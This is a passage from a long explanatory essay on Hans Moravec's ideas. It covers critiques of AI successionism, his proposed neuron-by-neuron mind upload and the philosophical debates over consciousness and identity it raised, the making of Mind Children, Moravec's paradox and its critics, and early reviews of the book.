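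Faggella asks for a worthy successor and so concedes that some successors would be unworthy, a possibility Moravec hardly considered. But the word "subsequently" needs an argument, because chess programs are far better at chess than any person and nobody thinks this gives them moral value. Even if moral value comes from richer experience, it doesn't follow that people have a duty to make way. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a "utility monster", a creature that gets so much more pleasure out of everything than people do that a strict utilitarian would have to sacrifice everyone to it. Most readers have concluded that something is wrong with strict utilitarianism.

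### What competition selects

According to Kulveit, defenders of succession often start from the modest claim that some form of it might one day happen and even be desirable. They then treat this as support for a much bolder claim, that the forms likely to happen if nobody prevents them are good.

Moravec expected machines to win a competition that favors heirs who build quickly, whether or not they are kind, happy or fond of music. The parts of human culture most likely to last are those that help with building, such as mathematics and engineering. His reasons for expecting succession therefore weaken his reasons for welcoming it. Getting the heirs he hoped for would require restraining this competition, which he thought nobody could do.

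Torres (2025) raises a harsher objection in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*. Twentieth-century eugenicists wanted certain human groups to dominate the rest, and Torres uses "digital eugenics" for the wish to replace the whole species with digital beings, whether uploaded people or separate AIs. The comparison is unfair to Moravec in one respect, because eugenicists had hundreds of thousands of people sterilized by force and he proposed nothing of the kind. It fits Faggella's definition better, since that ranks beings by moral worth. But Torres is right that in all these views, people keep their place in the world only as long as nothing better is available.

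Kulveit spends most of his essay on why people find succession attractive. People who build AI often know the arguments that it could be disastrous, but they also want to think well of themselves. Becoming obsolete is sad, and imagining extinction is frightening. Believing that machines are humanity's rightful heirs relieves all these tensions, because it lets builders see themselves as heroes and the loss as progress. Kulveit expects such beliefs to spread for this reason, whether or not they are true.

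This may well describe some people in the industry. It fits Moravec less well, because in 1978 there was no race to build thinking machines and hardly anyone expected them soon, though his sentence beginning "This may not be as bad as it sounds" is a fair example of the relief Kulveit has in mind. Explaining why people hold a belief doesn't show that it is false. One reader of *The Memetics of AI Successionism* objected that somebody could tell a similar story about those who fear AI, who may enjoy feeling that they know an important secret. Kulveit replied that people can produce profound-sounding reasons for almost any view about ultimate value, and that close to no philosophers endorse the kinds of successionism he describes. That is some evidence against them, but critics still have to answer the arguments one by one.

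The dispute has also reached the heads of AI companies. In November 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei denied that he or his company favors handing control of humanity's future to an AI. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that Amodei's writings suggest otherwise.

Kulveit proposes waiting. People could become much wiser, individually and together, and a wiser humanity might choose to hand over to machines after long reflection. Replacing humanity now could destroy things that nobody yet understands, and nobody could reverse it. Waiting would lose little by Moravec's own standards. A thousand-year delay would use up one millionth of the billion years that the Earth will probably remain habitable, and by Ord's estimate it would carry about a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction from natural causes. Moravec would have objected that no country can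 safely wait while its rivals go ahead, but that doesn't make the outcome of the race good.

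## Moving a human mind into a machine

Moravec knew that some readers would not want to leave the future to their machine heirs, however worthy. In the Analog essay, he called them "the egomaniacs among us". In the space essay, he included himself, writing that some people hoped to live for a few eons and explore the universe, and would not like being upstaged by their own creations. For them he proposed moving the mind from the brain into a computer.

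Moravec first considered and rejected two milder remedies. Genetic engineers might one day design better people as other engineers design aircraft, but he thought this was only building robots out of protein, which works in a narrow range of temperature and pressure and breaks down under radiation. It would also not help people already alive, who would find superior humans as threatening as superior machines. In the space essay he added a second remedy, transplanting a brain into a manufactured body. The new body could suit space or the sea floor, but the brain would be no cleverer than before. Moravec (1989) later noted in *After Life*, an article adapted from *Mind Children*, that neurons switch far more slowly than computer components, which is a reason to doubt that biology could overcome this limit.

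### The operation

The procedure is nearly the same in the Analog essay and the space essay:

1. The patient lies awake beside a computer that has human equivalence in the hardware sense but no program. A surgeon, probably a robot, numbs the skull and opens it.
2. The surgeon scans a clump of about 100 neurons near the surface, without damaging it, to learn its structure and chemistry.
3. The surgeon writes a program that behaves as the clump does and starts it on a small part of the computer.
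4. Fine wires bring the program the same signals that the clump receives, and the surgeon and patient check that its responses are accurate.
5. The surgeon puts tiny relays between the clump and the rest of the brain. The patient gets a button that connects the program in place of the clump.
6. The patient presses the button, releases it and presses it again. "There should be no difference."
7. The surgeon makes the new connection permanent, removes the clump and starts on the next one.

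Occasionally the surgeon combines several programs into one that is more efficient. By the time the skull is empty, the patient has not lost consciousness or even a train of thought. The surgeon then disconnects the old body and connects a new one, a step Moravec compared to fitting an artificial leg or a pacemaker.

He meant the details only to suggest how someone might do it, which is just as well, because the operation would take a very long time:

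40 billion neurons / 100 = 400 million clumps

400 million seconds / 31.6 million seconds in a year ≈ 12.7 years

That allows one second for each clump, barely enough for the patient to work the button. At that rate, the modern count of 86 billion neurons would take 27 years. To finish in ten hours, a surgeon would have to replace about 11,000 clumps a second, and the patient could test only a tiny sample.

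In *After Life*, Moravec described a faster method. The robot rests a hand full of microscopic instruments on the brain, models the whole top layer, and uses electrodes to override that layer while the patient holds down the button. Then it removes the layer and moves down to the next. If the brain is ten centimeters deep and each layer is half a millimeter thick, there are 200 layers, and at a minute each the operation takes a little over three hours. When the robot finally lifts out its hand, the body goes into spasms and dies, a detail Moravec had left out of the earlier versions.

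### What the button can show

A clump of 100 neurons is such a small part of the brain that the patient would probably notice nothing even if the computer were switched off. Doctors often find traces of small strokes in people who never noticed them, and such strokes kill far more than 100 neurons. The button is therefore mostly for reassurance, and the real test is the comparison of signals in step 4. The later method is better in this respect because a fault in 200 million neurons at once would be much harder to miss.

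Small errors could also add up. If one program in a million were faulty, the finished brain would contain 400 faulty clumps. The patient could no longer switch back to the old brain to compare, because the surgeon would have thrown it away. A test of a few seconds also cannot show how a program will behave over months. Real neurons change with experience, so a patient whose programs stayed fixed might pass every test in the operating room and then be unable to learn a new name.

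If engineers solved all this, pressing the button would show that the patient moves, speaks and remembers as before. The patient's report that everything feels the same would be weaker evidence than it seems, because an accurate program sends the mouth the same signals the neurons would have sent, whatever has happened to the experience. The test leaves open whether the machine feels anything and, if it does, whether it is the same person.

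### Whether the patient would go on feeling

In 1992 the philosopher John Searle imagined the operation going wrong in a way that nobody outside could detect. As silicon replaces the brain, the patient slowly goes blind. When doctors hold up a red object, the patient wants to shout that everything is dark, but hears their own voice, no longer under their control, calmly reporting a red object. Chalmers (1995) quotes the passage in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*.

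David Chalmers, a philosopher who thinks machines can be conscious, replied that no process in such a patient's head corresponds to the horror or the wish to shout. The remaining neurons behave just as they would have without the chips, and the chips do what the replaced neurons would have done. Searle's patient is possible only if thoughts can change while the brain's workings stay the same.

Chalmers then argued that the experience would not fade at all. ("Qualia" is the philosophers' word for how experiences feel, such as the redness of red.) The argument assumes the opposite and looks for trouble:

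1. Suppose a silicon copy of a brain, with parts that affect one another just as the neurons did, feels nothing.
2. Replace the neurons one at a time. The person's behavior never changes.
3. Somewhere along the way, the experience must either vanish all at once or fade.
4. If it vanishes at once, a single neuron makes the difference between a full inner life and none, which would be unlike any known law of nature.
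5. If it fades, someone halfway through sees pale pink at a basketball game and sincerely insists that the uniforms are bright red. This person is sane and attentive but wrong about every experience.
6. Both outcomes are very hard to believe, so the silicon copy probably does feel.

A second argument uses a switch much like Moravec's button. The surgeon installs a silicon backup for up to a tenth of the brain. If silicon made red things look blue, flipping the switch back and forth would make an apple look red, then blue, then red again, yet the person staring at it would notice nothing. Chalmers finds this even less believable. He adds that the experiment is unnecessary because the subject would certainly report no change, but he grants that the report would not be proof.

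People sometimes miss large changes. In experiments, many viewers fail to notice that part of a photograph keeps disappearing if the screen goes blank briefly between the two versions. But they see it as soon as they know where to look, and Chalmers's subject is already looking at the apple. Mogensen, in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, disputes step 3 instead. If consciousness has vague boundaries and depends on brain activity working as a whole, the patient might go through a period with no definite answer to whether anyone is conscious. The patient would then end up feeling nothing, but would never have had faded experiences and been wrong about them.

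Chalmers's argument is still a good reason to expect a careful replacement to preserve experience. But it requires the replacement to keep the brain's detailed organization, so it covers Moravec's operation less well than Chalmers's own. A surgeon who merges clumps into more efficient programs may keep only their outputs. The first thing Moravec wanted to do was run much faster than a brain. Chalmers admits that the switch argument does not directly cover such a system, though he thinks it would be odd if speed alone made a difference.

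### Whether it would be the same person

Moravec (1986), in *Dualism Through Reductionism*, answered people who accepted that the machine would think and feel but said it would be somebody else. He called their view body identity, since it ties a person to particular flesh. His own view, pattern identity, ties a person to the process going on in the head and body: "If the process is preserved, I am preserved. The rest is mere jelly." *Pattern Identity*, an essay hostile to uploading, locates the same case on pages 116 to 122 of *Mind Children* and calls it the most complete statement of the view in print.

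Moravec explained the idea with a matter transmitter, a science-fiction device that scans a person, takes the body apart and sends a description to a receiver, which builds a duplicate from local atoms. On the body view, this kills the person, while on the pattern view the person has travelled. If two receivers pick up the signal, Moravec held that both duplicates are the original person, just as a sentence printed in a thousand books is one sentence. In his view, nothing is lost if one duplicate is destroyed at the moment of arrival, but destroying either after they have lived apart for a year is murder, because each has changed.

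Two years earlier, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit had used almost the same device. In one version, a scanner on Earth sends a replica of a man to Mars without destroying the original, but damages the original's heart. The man on Earth has a few days to live and can talk to his replica. Parfit thought that whether the replica is really the same man is an empty question. In his view, what matters is that someone will have the man's memories, character and plans, and dying with such a replica in existence is about as good as ordinary survival.

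Parfit's version is more careful. If both of Moravec's duplicates are the person who stepped into the transmitter, they must be the same person as each other, yet a year later one could be in Rome and the other in prison. Parfit avoids this problem by giving up the claim that survival requires being the same person. Moravec came close to this view when he wrote that someone restored from a recent backup tape would be slightly different but that "most of you would be saved".

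Ordinary medicine offers some support for the idea that a person could survive through a backup. Certain sedatives let patients talk during a procedure and remember nothing afterwards, and nobody thinks a person has died. Someone who makes a backup tape on Monday, dies in a crash on Friday and is restored from the tape has lost four days in much the same way. But the sedated patient wakes in the same brain, while the person in the car may expect the crash to be the last thing they ever feel. Moravec dismissed this fear as a leftover from the time when everyone had only one copy, and compared it to the fear of flying. We know flying is fairly safe because we can count the crashes, but no count could show whether the person in the car will wake up, since the copy will remember waking up in either case.

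If Moravec was right about patterns, there was no need to replace the brain slowly. He accepted this in 1986 and offered an instant scan to readers squeamish about surgery. Slow replacement appeals mainly to people who suspect that the body matters, because living bodies also replace their material little by little. But if a second surgeon saved all 400 million clumps and reassembled them in the old skull, the patient would wake in the old body beside a machine that also claimed to be the patient. (Thomas Hobbes raised this puzzle in the 17th century about a ship whose owner replaces every plank while someone else collects the old ones.) Slow replacement would then look like delayed copying, no safer than the instant scan.

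### Minds and their bodies

The literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles objected to the assumption that a mind can be separated from its body. According to the review *Pernicious Couplings and Living in the Splice*, her six-year project began when she read *Mind Children*. In *How We Became Posthuman* (1999), she argues that once engineers of the 1940s had defined information as separate from whatever carries it, it was easy to imagine it as a fluid that could flow between containers without loss. She calls Moravec's operation the "Moravec test", a successor to Alan Turing's proposed test, which judges a machine's intelligence from typed answers alone. In her view, both tests leave out the body, even though how a person thinks depends on the body they have.

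Moravec gave his patients a body in the style and color of their choice, but he treated it as an accessory. A brain responds to hormones, blood sugar and a pounding heart as well as to signals from other neurons. A program modeled only on clumps of neurons would miss some of these effects, and it is hard to say what fear would be like without them. People paralyzed from the neck down keep their memories and most of their character, which suggests that a mind can survive losing much of its body, though hormones still reach their brains. Hayles gives a good reason to expect the person in the machine to change, but she does not show that the machine would contain no person at all.

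The New Atlantis, an American journal of technology and society, compares uploading to a voodoo priest trapping a soul in a doll. Moravec might not have objected to the comparison, since he wrote of removing the mind ("some would say soul") from the brain and put "dualism" in his 1986 title. He thought a person would survive even if programmers rewrote the program so thoroughly that none of its steps matched the original. He then asked whether the program has to run at all, or whether a description of the person in a book would be enough, but he didn't answer. The question is awkward for him because nobody would need the operation if an unread description were enough.

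### Faster, safer and further away

The patient's new computer has a control marked "speed". During the operation it is set to "slow", to keep pace with the remaining neurons, and afterwards the patient turns it up and thinks a thousand times as fast. A one-second pause in conversation would then feel like almost 17 minutes. In *After Life*, Moravec expected patients to delay boredom by editing their own programs, and to enlarge their memories, since each month would feel like most of a century.

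Moravec overlooked the cost of making the mind a thousand times faster. The computer by the operating table only matches a brain, so the speedup would take roughly a thousand times the hardware, unless the combined programs turned out to be far more efficient than neurons. At his steady rate of a tenfold improvement every five years, the faster machine would take fifteen years to fall to the first one's price.

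Copies would protect the patient against accidents. With frequent backups, Moravec wrote, personal death might become "virtually meaningless". A mind could also travel as a radio signal to a waiting computer on the Moon. The signal takes 1.3 seconds, but sending all of it takes much longer. Moravec later put the brain's memory at 10^14 bytes, and the laser link that NASA tested from lunar orbit in 2013 carried 622 million bits a second:

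8 × 10^14 bits / 622 million bits per second ≈ 1.3 million seconds, or 15 days

The Apollo astronauts reached the moon in about three days, sooner than the transmitted mind would arrive. A faster link would fix this, and on longer journeys a signal would be much faster than a spacecraft. The most exotic trip, in the space essay, is to the surface of a neutron star, where a mind in a body built from nuclear matter might think a million times as fast as usual. The original could stay switched off at home until the copy's new memories arrived. If the original stayed awake, there would be two people with different memories.

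### From one mind to a communal one

Moravec's answer was to merge them. Each memory would carry a label for the body in which it happened, much as memories now carry a rough date. He expected this to become possible once people understood how the programs of a mind are organized. It would be hard, because brains do not store memories as separate records, and many memories share the same connections. Artificial neural networks hint at the difficulty. Engineers can often average two networks trained further from the same starting point and keep the skills of both, but averaging two networks trained separately from scratch usually ruins them. Two recent copies of one person might therefore merge far more easily than two strangers.

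Moravec expected strangers to merge too, by exchanging selected memories, skills and attitudes. He called this a superior form of communication. Nobody could carry all the world's knowledge, so people would choose what to hold at any time. Other people's skills would often be better than their own, and the incentive to switch would be "overwhelming". The result would be "a gradual erosion of individuality" and a very powerful community mind.

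Moravec thought other animals could join too, and named dolphins, elephants, whales and perhaps giant squid. He credited some of them with brains up to twenty times the size of ours, but the largest known brain, the sperm whale's, is about six times as heavy as a human one. He saw the difference between their minds and ours as a problem of translation, and did not discuss whether the animals would want to take part. If the expanding civilization met another, the two might fuse as well, until the whole universe became a single thinking thing.

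Moving into a machine seems a poor fit for an egomaniac, because little of the original mind might remain. Suppose a patient replaces 5 percent of their remaining original memories and skills with better ones in each year of experience. After a hundred years of experience, 0.6 percent of the originals are left. At a thousand times normal speed, those hundred years take about five weeks.

Moravec never promised that moving into machines would do more than delay the loss of people's humanness. In the Analog essay, he asked how people could keep their essential humanness "at least temporarily until we think of something better". By 1986 he had concluded that in the long run it makes no difference whether machines carry on alone or with transferred people, because competition would shape both into the same thing. He conceded that "personal death is not banished", but thought it would matter less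 because someone dissolved into the common pool of memories could at first be put back together.

A patient could refuse to trade memories, but would then fall behind those who did, which the operation was meant to prevent. A complete backup of the old self wouldn't help, because the restored person would be as outclassed as before. Moravec could fairly reply that people already change a great deal. A woman of seventy remembers little of being seven, and nobody says the girl died. But she changed slowly, and mostly through things that happened to her.

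### Earlier versions of the idea

The ideas of transferring minds and of a communal mind predate Moravec's essays. In *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (1929), the physicist J. D. Bernal imagined brains living in mechanical bodies and joining into compound minds, which would outlive their members by replacing them one at a time. *Introduction to Dialogues*, a study of the Polish novelist Stanisław Lem, quotes a passage in which the mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote that only technical difficulties seem to prevent us from telegraphing a person's pattern from place to place.

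Lem's *Dialogues* appeared in 1957, and the sixth dialogue discusses in detail how to transplant a brain into an artificial network built for it. According to Owczarek's *Rozważania o filozofii umysłu na podstawie Dialogów Stanisława Lema* (2018), Lem treated joining two brains as a step toward moving mental processes out of one, so the idea of transferring a mind through a working connection may be his. But he was gloomier about merging, because he thought joining two brains would create a new consciousness and end both of the old ones.

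In 1971 the medical researcher George Martin proposed freezing brains until computers could read out their contents (Prisco 2010). He, too, expected the people recovered this way to speed up cultural evolution.

Moravec may well have invented the conscious patient and the button. The earliest philosophical replacement story that Chalmers lists dates from 1980, a year after *Analog* printed the essay. On the 2003 web page *MindChildren*, a former Caltech student recalls that Moravec sent him an early article, around 1976, on moving a brain into a computer neuron by neuron. The memory was then more than 25 years old, but it fits the first date on the popular essay.

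### Brain emulation in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now call a working computer copy of a particular brain a whole brain emulation, and nobody has made one of a person or even of a mouse. The most complete wiring maps are of very small brains. In October 2024 a collaboration published a map of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons and 50 million connections. A simple simulation based on it correctly predicted some of the neurons that make a fly feed when it tastes sugar. In April 2025 another group published a map of one cubic millimeter of a mouse's visual cortex, with about 500 million connections, along with recordings of activity in many of the same neurons. A human brain has more than a million times that volume. The Chinese simulation of 2026 had as many neurons as a human brain but did not copy a particular person's brain.

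All these maps come from dead tissue cut into extremely thin slices. Moravec's surgeon needs to read the same detail in a living brain without harming it, and no scanner can show nearly that much. An ordinary MRI scan shows blocks about a millimeter across, each containing tens of thousands of cells.

The nearest thing to his button is a device that Theodore Berger and colleagues tested on rats in 2011. They recorded how part of the hippocampus, a region needed for forming memories, changed the signals passing through it, and built a mathematical model of the change. Then they disrupted the region with a drug, and the rats did badly on a memory task. When electrodes supplied the signals the model predicted, the rats remembered again. In 2018 some of the same researchers used a similar device to improve the recall of epilepsy patients by about a third. It worked alongside the patients' neurons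 without replacing any.

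## How the essays became the book Mind Children

Harvard University Press published *Mind Children* in October 1988, almost ten years after *Analog* printed the popular essay. By his own later account, Moravec had hoped in the 1970s that somebody would pay for a crash program to build a computer as powerful as a brain, but nobody did. In 2004 he recalled that by the end of the decade he was counting on a smaller effort, comparable to that of the weapons laboratories, which might give a supercomputer the necessary power in about twenty years. By the mid-1980s he no longer expected even that, and he decided to present his thinking "more rigorously and more dispassionately" in a book. His curriculum vitae, *Hans P. Moravec*, lists consulting work from 1983 to 1992 for one of the weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore, on the use of supercomputers in robotics and space.

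In the preface to his 1998 book, Moravec writes that he also decided to redo his estimates and expand the essay because AI researchers were buying cheaper computers instead of more powerful ones. He reasoned that the power of each machine could not fall forever. In 1976 he was trying to persuade his colleagues to demand bigger computers, but by 1988 he no longer needed to, because he expected falling prices to bring the hardware to everyone.

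### Robots that move

At Carnegie Mellon, Moravec ran a laboratory for mobile robots, which became the main subject of the first half of his argument. *Robots That Rove* (Moravec, 1984) added new material before the closing pages of the space essay, which it reused almost word for word. A newsletter on biomedical computing printed the article in June 1985. The printed version filled only three pages, so it was probably much shorter than the surviving text.

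Moravec corrected some of his figures, reducing killer whales' brains from seven times human size to five and elephants' from five times to three. In 1978 he had called the people who wanted to halt technology a "vociferous minority", but he now described their demand as only an occasionally fashionable idea and dropped the comparison with religious cults. He kept the arithmetic error in the vision estimate. He also wrote that computers had improved a thousandfold per dollar every decade, ten times the rate he had used before, which put human equivalence only twenty years away.

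The new argument is that intelligence follows from moving about. Plants and animals diverged two billion years ago, and no plant shows any sign of thinking. Octopuses have big brains, unlike clams, which are also mollusks but mostly stay in one place. An animal that travels keeps meeting new situations, and a wrong move can take it over a cliff, so natural selection favors animals that handle surprises well. Moravec thought laboratory robots were already under the same pressure, and that mobile ones were the most likely route to machines with common sense.

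The comparison with animals suggests at most that a species has to move to become intelligent. Movement isn't enough, since jellyfish have been swimming for half a billion years without becoming intelligent. Moravec's evidence from the laboratory is better. A robot arm on an assembly line meets nearly the same conditions every time, so its owners save money by using specialized methods that would fail anywhere else. A mobile robot can't rely on such methods. When Moravec's group tried to adapt the programming languages written for robot arms, they found that these languages were designed for a fixed order of steps, while a mobile robot constantly has to switch tasks.

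His example is a robot named Uranus, sent down a hall to fetch a cup from behind the third door. Posters and poor light hide the second door from its cameras, so it miscounts and turns in at the fourth, which leads to a stairwell. Another program continuously estimates the chance of a drop nearby. As that estimate rises, so does the priority of a program for dealing with cliffs, which takes control, stops the robot and backs it away. Someone watching might conclude that the robot saw the stairs and was so frightened that it forgot the cup. Moravec defended that description, arguing that an octopus that breaks off a hunt at a hint of danger behaves in much the same way, and that most people are willing to call the octopus afraid.

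Moravec reused the cup-fetching robot in the book and gave it more feelings. One passage appears in biblio-excerptise's *Mind Children*, a reader's page of excerpts and comments. In the passage, the robot finds the door closed and keeps saying "knock knock" until someone opens it. Moravec compares it to a wasp that reopens its burrow every time an experimenter moves the caterpillar it has left outside. He proposes a program that detects repetition and sends a weak pain signal each time, so that the robot becomes bored and gives up. The reader objected that a robot sent to wake somebody ought to keep knocking.

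Leithauser's *New Yorker* review, *No Loyalty to DNA* (1989), raised a more basic objection. Moravec first puts "pleasure" and "pain" in quotation marks, as names for messages that encourage or interrupt an activity, but then drops the marks and writes as if the robot felt them. The objection also applies to Uranus, because the robot's resemblance to a frightened animal can't show whether it feels anything when a priority number rises.

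Language models later picked up a good deal of common sense from text, without moving. Moravec had not ruled out other routes. He expected two lines of research to meet in the middle, one starting from perception and movement and the other from reasoning. But he had in mind reasoning programs that people wrote by hand.

### What the book kept and added

| | Essays of 1976–78 | *Robots That Rove*, 1984 | *Mind Children*, 1988 |
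|---|---|---|---|
| Basis for the brain estimate | Neurons; vision | Vision | Retina |
| Route to intelligence | More computing power | Mobile robots, with more computing power | The same |
| Machines as successors | In the popular versions | Yes | Yes |
| Ways to transfer a mind | One | Four | At least three |
| Computer viruses and evolving software | No | No | Yes |
| Recreating the dead by simulation | No | No | Yes |

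The largest omission is the design for linking a million processors, which Moravec had already left out of the space essay. None of the main reviews of *Mind Children* mentions it. In the book, Moravec no longer used compute power, the measure based on how unpredictable a machine is, to set the figure for the brain, but he still used it to rate computers. He explained the measure with two children's stories about a cat. The story in which the cat has fur and claws gives the listener almost no new information, while the one in which it has a hat and a gun gives much more.

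The additional methods of mind transfer date from 1984. Besides the operation with the button, Moravec proposed an instant scan and a small computer that a person would wear for years while it learned to imitate them. The last method uses the corpus callosum, the thick bundle of nerve fibers that joins the two halves of the brain. Surgeons had cut it in some patients with epilepsy and found surprisingly few ill effects. Moravec proposed connecting the cut ends to a computer that would monitor the signals between the halves, learn to add its own, and take over as the old brain died. At least two of the additions, the wearable computer and the corpus callosum connection, are in the book. They depend more on the pattern view of identity than the original operation does, since a good imitator need not work like the brain it imitates.

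In the book, Moravec also gave much more weight to the idea that culture is taking over from genes. In the space essay, he had put it as a kind of formula: people evolve by DNA, sex and death, and machines by language, science and technology. By 1984 he was writing that machinery evolves entirely through culture. In the passages collected in *All quotes from Hans Moravec’s Mind Children*, he calls the result a "new genetic takeover", complete when machines can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves without help. The term comes from the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith, who suggested that the first living things were clay crystals, and that carbon-based molecules formed on them and later no longer needed them.

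Moravec put the steps in order in his 1989 article. Genes collect information over billions of years by trial and error. Nervous systems that can learn collect it much faster, in the connections between cells. But what an animal learns is lost when it dies, and only culture lets the next generation start where the last one stopped. Until now culture has needed human brains, and Moravec claims that it soon won't. This describes what machines might be able to do more clearly than anything in the essays does. It doesn't strengthen his case that people should be pleased, because people, unlike clay crystals, have something to lose.

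Other speculations are new. One is a robot shaped like a bush, which Picciano, in *Hans Moravec’s Book*, describes by reprinting M. Mitchell Waldrop's *New York Times* review. Its trunk splits into two arms, the arms into four fingers, those into eight smaller ones, and so on down to about a trillion microscopic tips. That takes forty doublings:

2^40 ≈ 1.1 trillion

NASA later gave Moravec $224,000 to study the idea. Another speculation depends on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome happens in some universe. A computer guesses the answer to a hard problem and destroys everything if the guess is wrong, so any survivors see a correct answer.

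Moravec had written even more of this kind. *Harvard Doesn't Publish Science Fiction* (Moravec 1988), a set of three pieces, appeared in an anthology eight months before the book came out. He had drafts of two of them by July 1986, while he was working on the book, and the title suggests that he had once hoped to include them. If the press did ask him to cut speculation, the book still contains plenty of it.

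McCarthy, who had criticized the 1976 paper in detail, refereed the manuscript for Harvard. In *Review of Moravec's Mind Children* (1986), he recommended publication because readers would find many of the book's ideas interesting, though not all of them convincing. He asked Moravec to admit more openly to wishful thinking, especially about extremely small computers, and to consider expanding the chapter on personal identity. He liked the material on skyhooks (cables in orbit that would lift cargo into space) but saw little connection with the rest of the book. He called the projections of computer speed dull, "though not inaccurate", and rather well known, and his only objection to the price curve was that everybody had already seen it. He did not reopen their old argument about how much computing power AI needed.

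### Moravec's paradox

By far the best-known idea from the essays is that computers do worst at seeing, hearing, language and common sense, which come naturally to people. In one sentence of the space essay, Moravec reasoned that large parts of the nervous system do this work, and that computers would probably have to process as much data to match it.

*Robots That Rove* presented the observation as a puzzle. An average computer of 1984 could add a million large numbers a second, and programs that reasoned about narrow subjects ran at about human speed. Yet a computer of the same kind had taken five hours to drive the Cart across a room. Moravec explained the difference by how long each ability had been evolving. Animals had been sensing and moving for a billion years, and common sense was perhaps a million years old. He called deep thinking "little more than a parlor trick" that some people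 had learned in the last few thousand years.

He backed this with a calculation. Take one hundred-millionth of the brain's neurons, about a thousand cells, and rewire them as an efficient adding circuit. By his estimate they could do a thousand sums a second. The whole brain, rewired in the same way, could do

1,000 × 100,000,000 = 10^11 sums a second

This is 100,000 times as many as the computer. People are slow at sums because their brains are badly organized for arithmetic, so machines can easily beat them. People see well because a large part of the brain is organized for seeing about as efficiently as the imaginary adder is for adding, and a machine would have to match all that computing to compete.

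*Mind Children* contains the version of the argument that people now quote. Moravec writes that computers can fairly easily match adults at checkers or on intelligence tests, but that giving them a one-year-old's perception and mobility is difficult or impossible. He calls reasoning the "thinnest veneer of human thought" and says it depends on older, mostly unconscious knowledge of how to sense and act. He also changes his estimate of the age of abstract thought from a few thousand years to less than 100,000. Others later gave the name Moravec's paradox to the contrast between computers' skill at reasoning and their weakness in perception and mobility. In *The Universal Robot*, he illustrated it with two desk-sized computers at Carnegie Mellon that played chess at grandmaster level, when robotics could have supplied only a complicated and unreliable machine for moving the pieces.

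Language fits this explanation badly. It is recent in evolutionary terms, so it should have been easy for computers, but Moravec had listed it among the things they did worst. He could answer that language depends on common sense and everything common sense depends on, but so does most reasoning outside games and mathematics.

In January 2026 the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argued, in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, that the paradox is neither true nor useful. He wrote that nobody has tested it. A test would need a fair sample of tasks, each rated for how hard it is for people and for machines. Researchers instead discuss the tasks that interest them, which are mostly easy for people and hard for machines, or the reverse. They ignore tasks that are easy for both, such as tic-tac-toe, and tasks that seem hard for both, such as predicting hit songs.

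Suppose there are 400 tasks, 100 of each kind:

| | Easy for machines | Hard for machines |
|---|---|---|
| Easy for people | 100, ignored | 100, discussed |
| Hard for people | 100, discussed | 100, ignored |

In the full set, how hard a task is for people doesn't predict how hard it is for machines, but among the 200 tasks that researchers discuss, those that are harder for people are always easier for machines. This is a good objection to using the paradox as a general rule. It is a weaker objection to the book, where Moravec compared particular abilities and tried to explain the difference.

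Narayanan also doubts the explanation. The programs Moravec praised for reasoning, such as STRIPS, which planned how a robot could push blocks around, worked only in closed worlds with fixed rules. Reasoning about law or science needs common sense, which was supposed to be the hard part, so reasoning may not be a separate skill that machines can master easily. Moravec had conceded much of this. In *ripples and puddles*, from 2000, he wrote that no reasoning program came near the depth of ordinary human thought, and that even the most ambitious attempt to encode common sense would lack any understanding of sights and sounds. In the "veneer" passage itself, he wrote that reasoning works only because of what lies under it. He never explained why reasoning should then be easy for a machine with nothing underneath.

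Narayanan's last main objection is that the paradox doesn't predict anything. Computer vision was a standard example of a hard problem until the breakthrough of about 2012, which used ideas mostly older than Moravec's book. Narayanan adds that the breakthrough had to wait for graphics processors. This is close to what Moravec's explanation implies, that seeing is hard only until computers are fast enough. The two graphics cards that trained AlexNet had a combined peak of about 3 × 10^12 operations a second. By Moravec's figures, the visual system is about a tenth of the brain, or 10^12 operations a second on his 1988 estimate. The match is partly luck, since the cards were training the network and running it takes far less computing power. It still counts against the popular belief that perception will always come last, and in favor of the argument from computing power that Moravec had been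 making since 1976.

Narayanan suspects that the ability to check answers matters more than evolution does. A chess program can play millions of games and learn at once which moves won, but nobody can instantly grade millions of legal arguments. Both accounts fit the fact that mathematics is now ahead of robotics. They differ on reasoning that nobody can check quickly, and the models' weakness there favors Narayanan's account.

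Automated driving also supports the distinction between closed and open settings. In *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec reports that an experimental vehicle crossed the United States in 1995 and drove itself more than 95 percent of the way using a 25-MIPS laptop, which he estimates was less powerful than a goldfish's brain. Highways are orderly, and handling the rest of driving took decades longer.

### What the reviewers made of it

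The first reviewers disagreed about what the book predicted. *Kirkus Reviews* (1988) wrote that the robots would not take over, since Moravec preferred a partnership in which people see through robots' eyes and perhaps live on as copies. Five weeks later, Perrin (1988), in *Anything We Can Do They Can Do Better*, wrote in *The Washington Post* that the robots would take over the Earth and then the universe. Perrin was right about the book's ending, and he quotes a sentence in which people live for a time off the robots' work and then, like aged parents, "silently fade away". *Kirkus* seems to have mistaken the middle of the book for its conclusion.

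Perrin guessed that *Mind Children* was the most lurid book Harvard University Press had ever published, but he took it seriously. As support, he cited a book on Japanese industry by the journalist Frederik Schodt, which described factories that ran at night with nobody inside. This support is weak because such factories succeed by keeping everything in its place, which by Moravec's own 1984 argument makes them a poor guide to machines that can cope anywhere.

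Waldrop, a reporter for the journal *Science*, thought the chapters on robotics were worth the price of the book. He agreed with Moravec that thought is a form of information processing, but complained that the book barely argued for this view. The machines could be humanity's heirs only if they were conscious, and Moravec said little more than that consciousness would emerge once they were complex enough. Waldrop also faulted the book for lacking any real discussion of jobs, human dignity or war, although armies had long paid for much of the research.

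Leithauser found the book invigorating. He thought Moravec was so honest about how hard it is to make robots move that readers should respect even his outlandish predictions. But he, too, regretted that Moravec skipped the question of whether a machine can duplicate everything a mind does. He also wondered what would become of art, since readers understand *Hamlet* or *Gilgamesh* across the centuries partly because they too will die. People who had made themselves immortal, he thought, might no longer be human in the sense that matters.

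The physicist Roger Penrose was the harshest. Writing in The New York Review of Books in February 1990, he set out three positions:

1. Thinking is computation, and any machine that does the right computation is conscious.
2. A computer could imitate everything a brain does, but it would feel nothing.
3. Brains do something that no computer can imitate.

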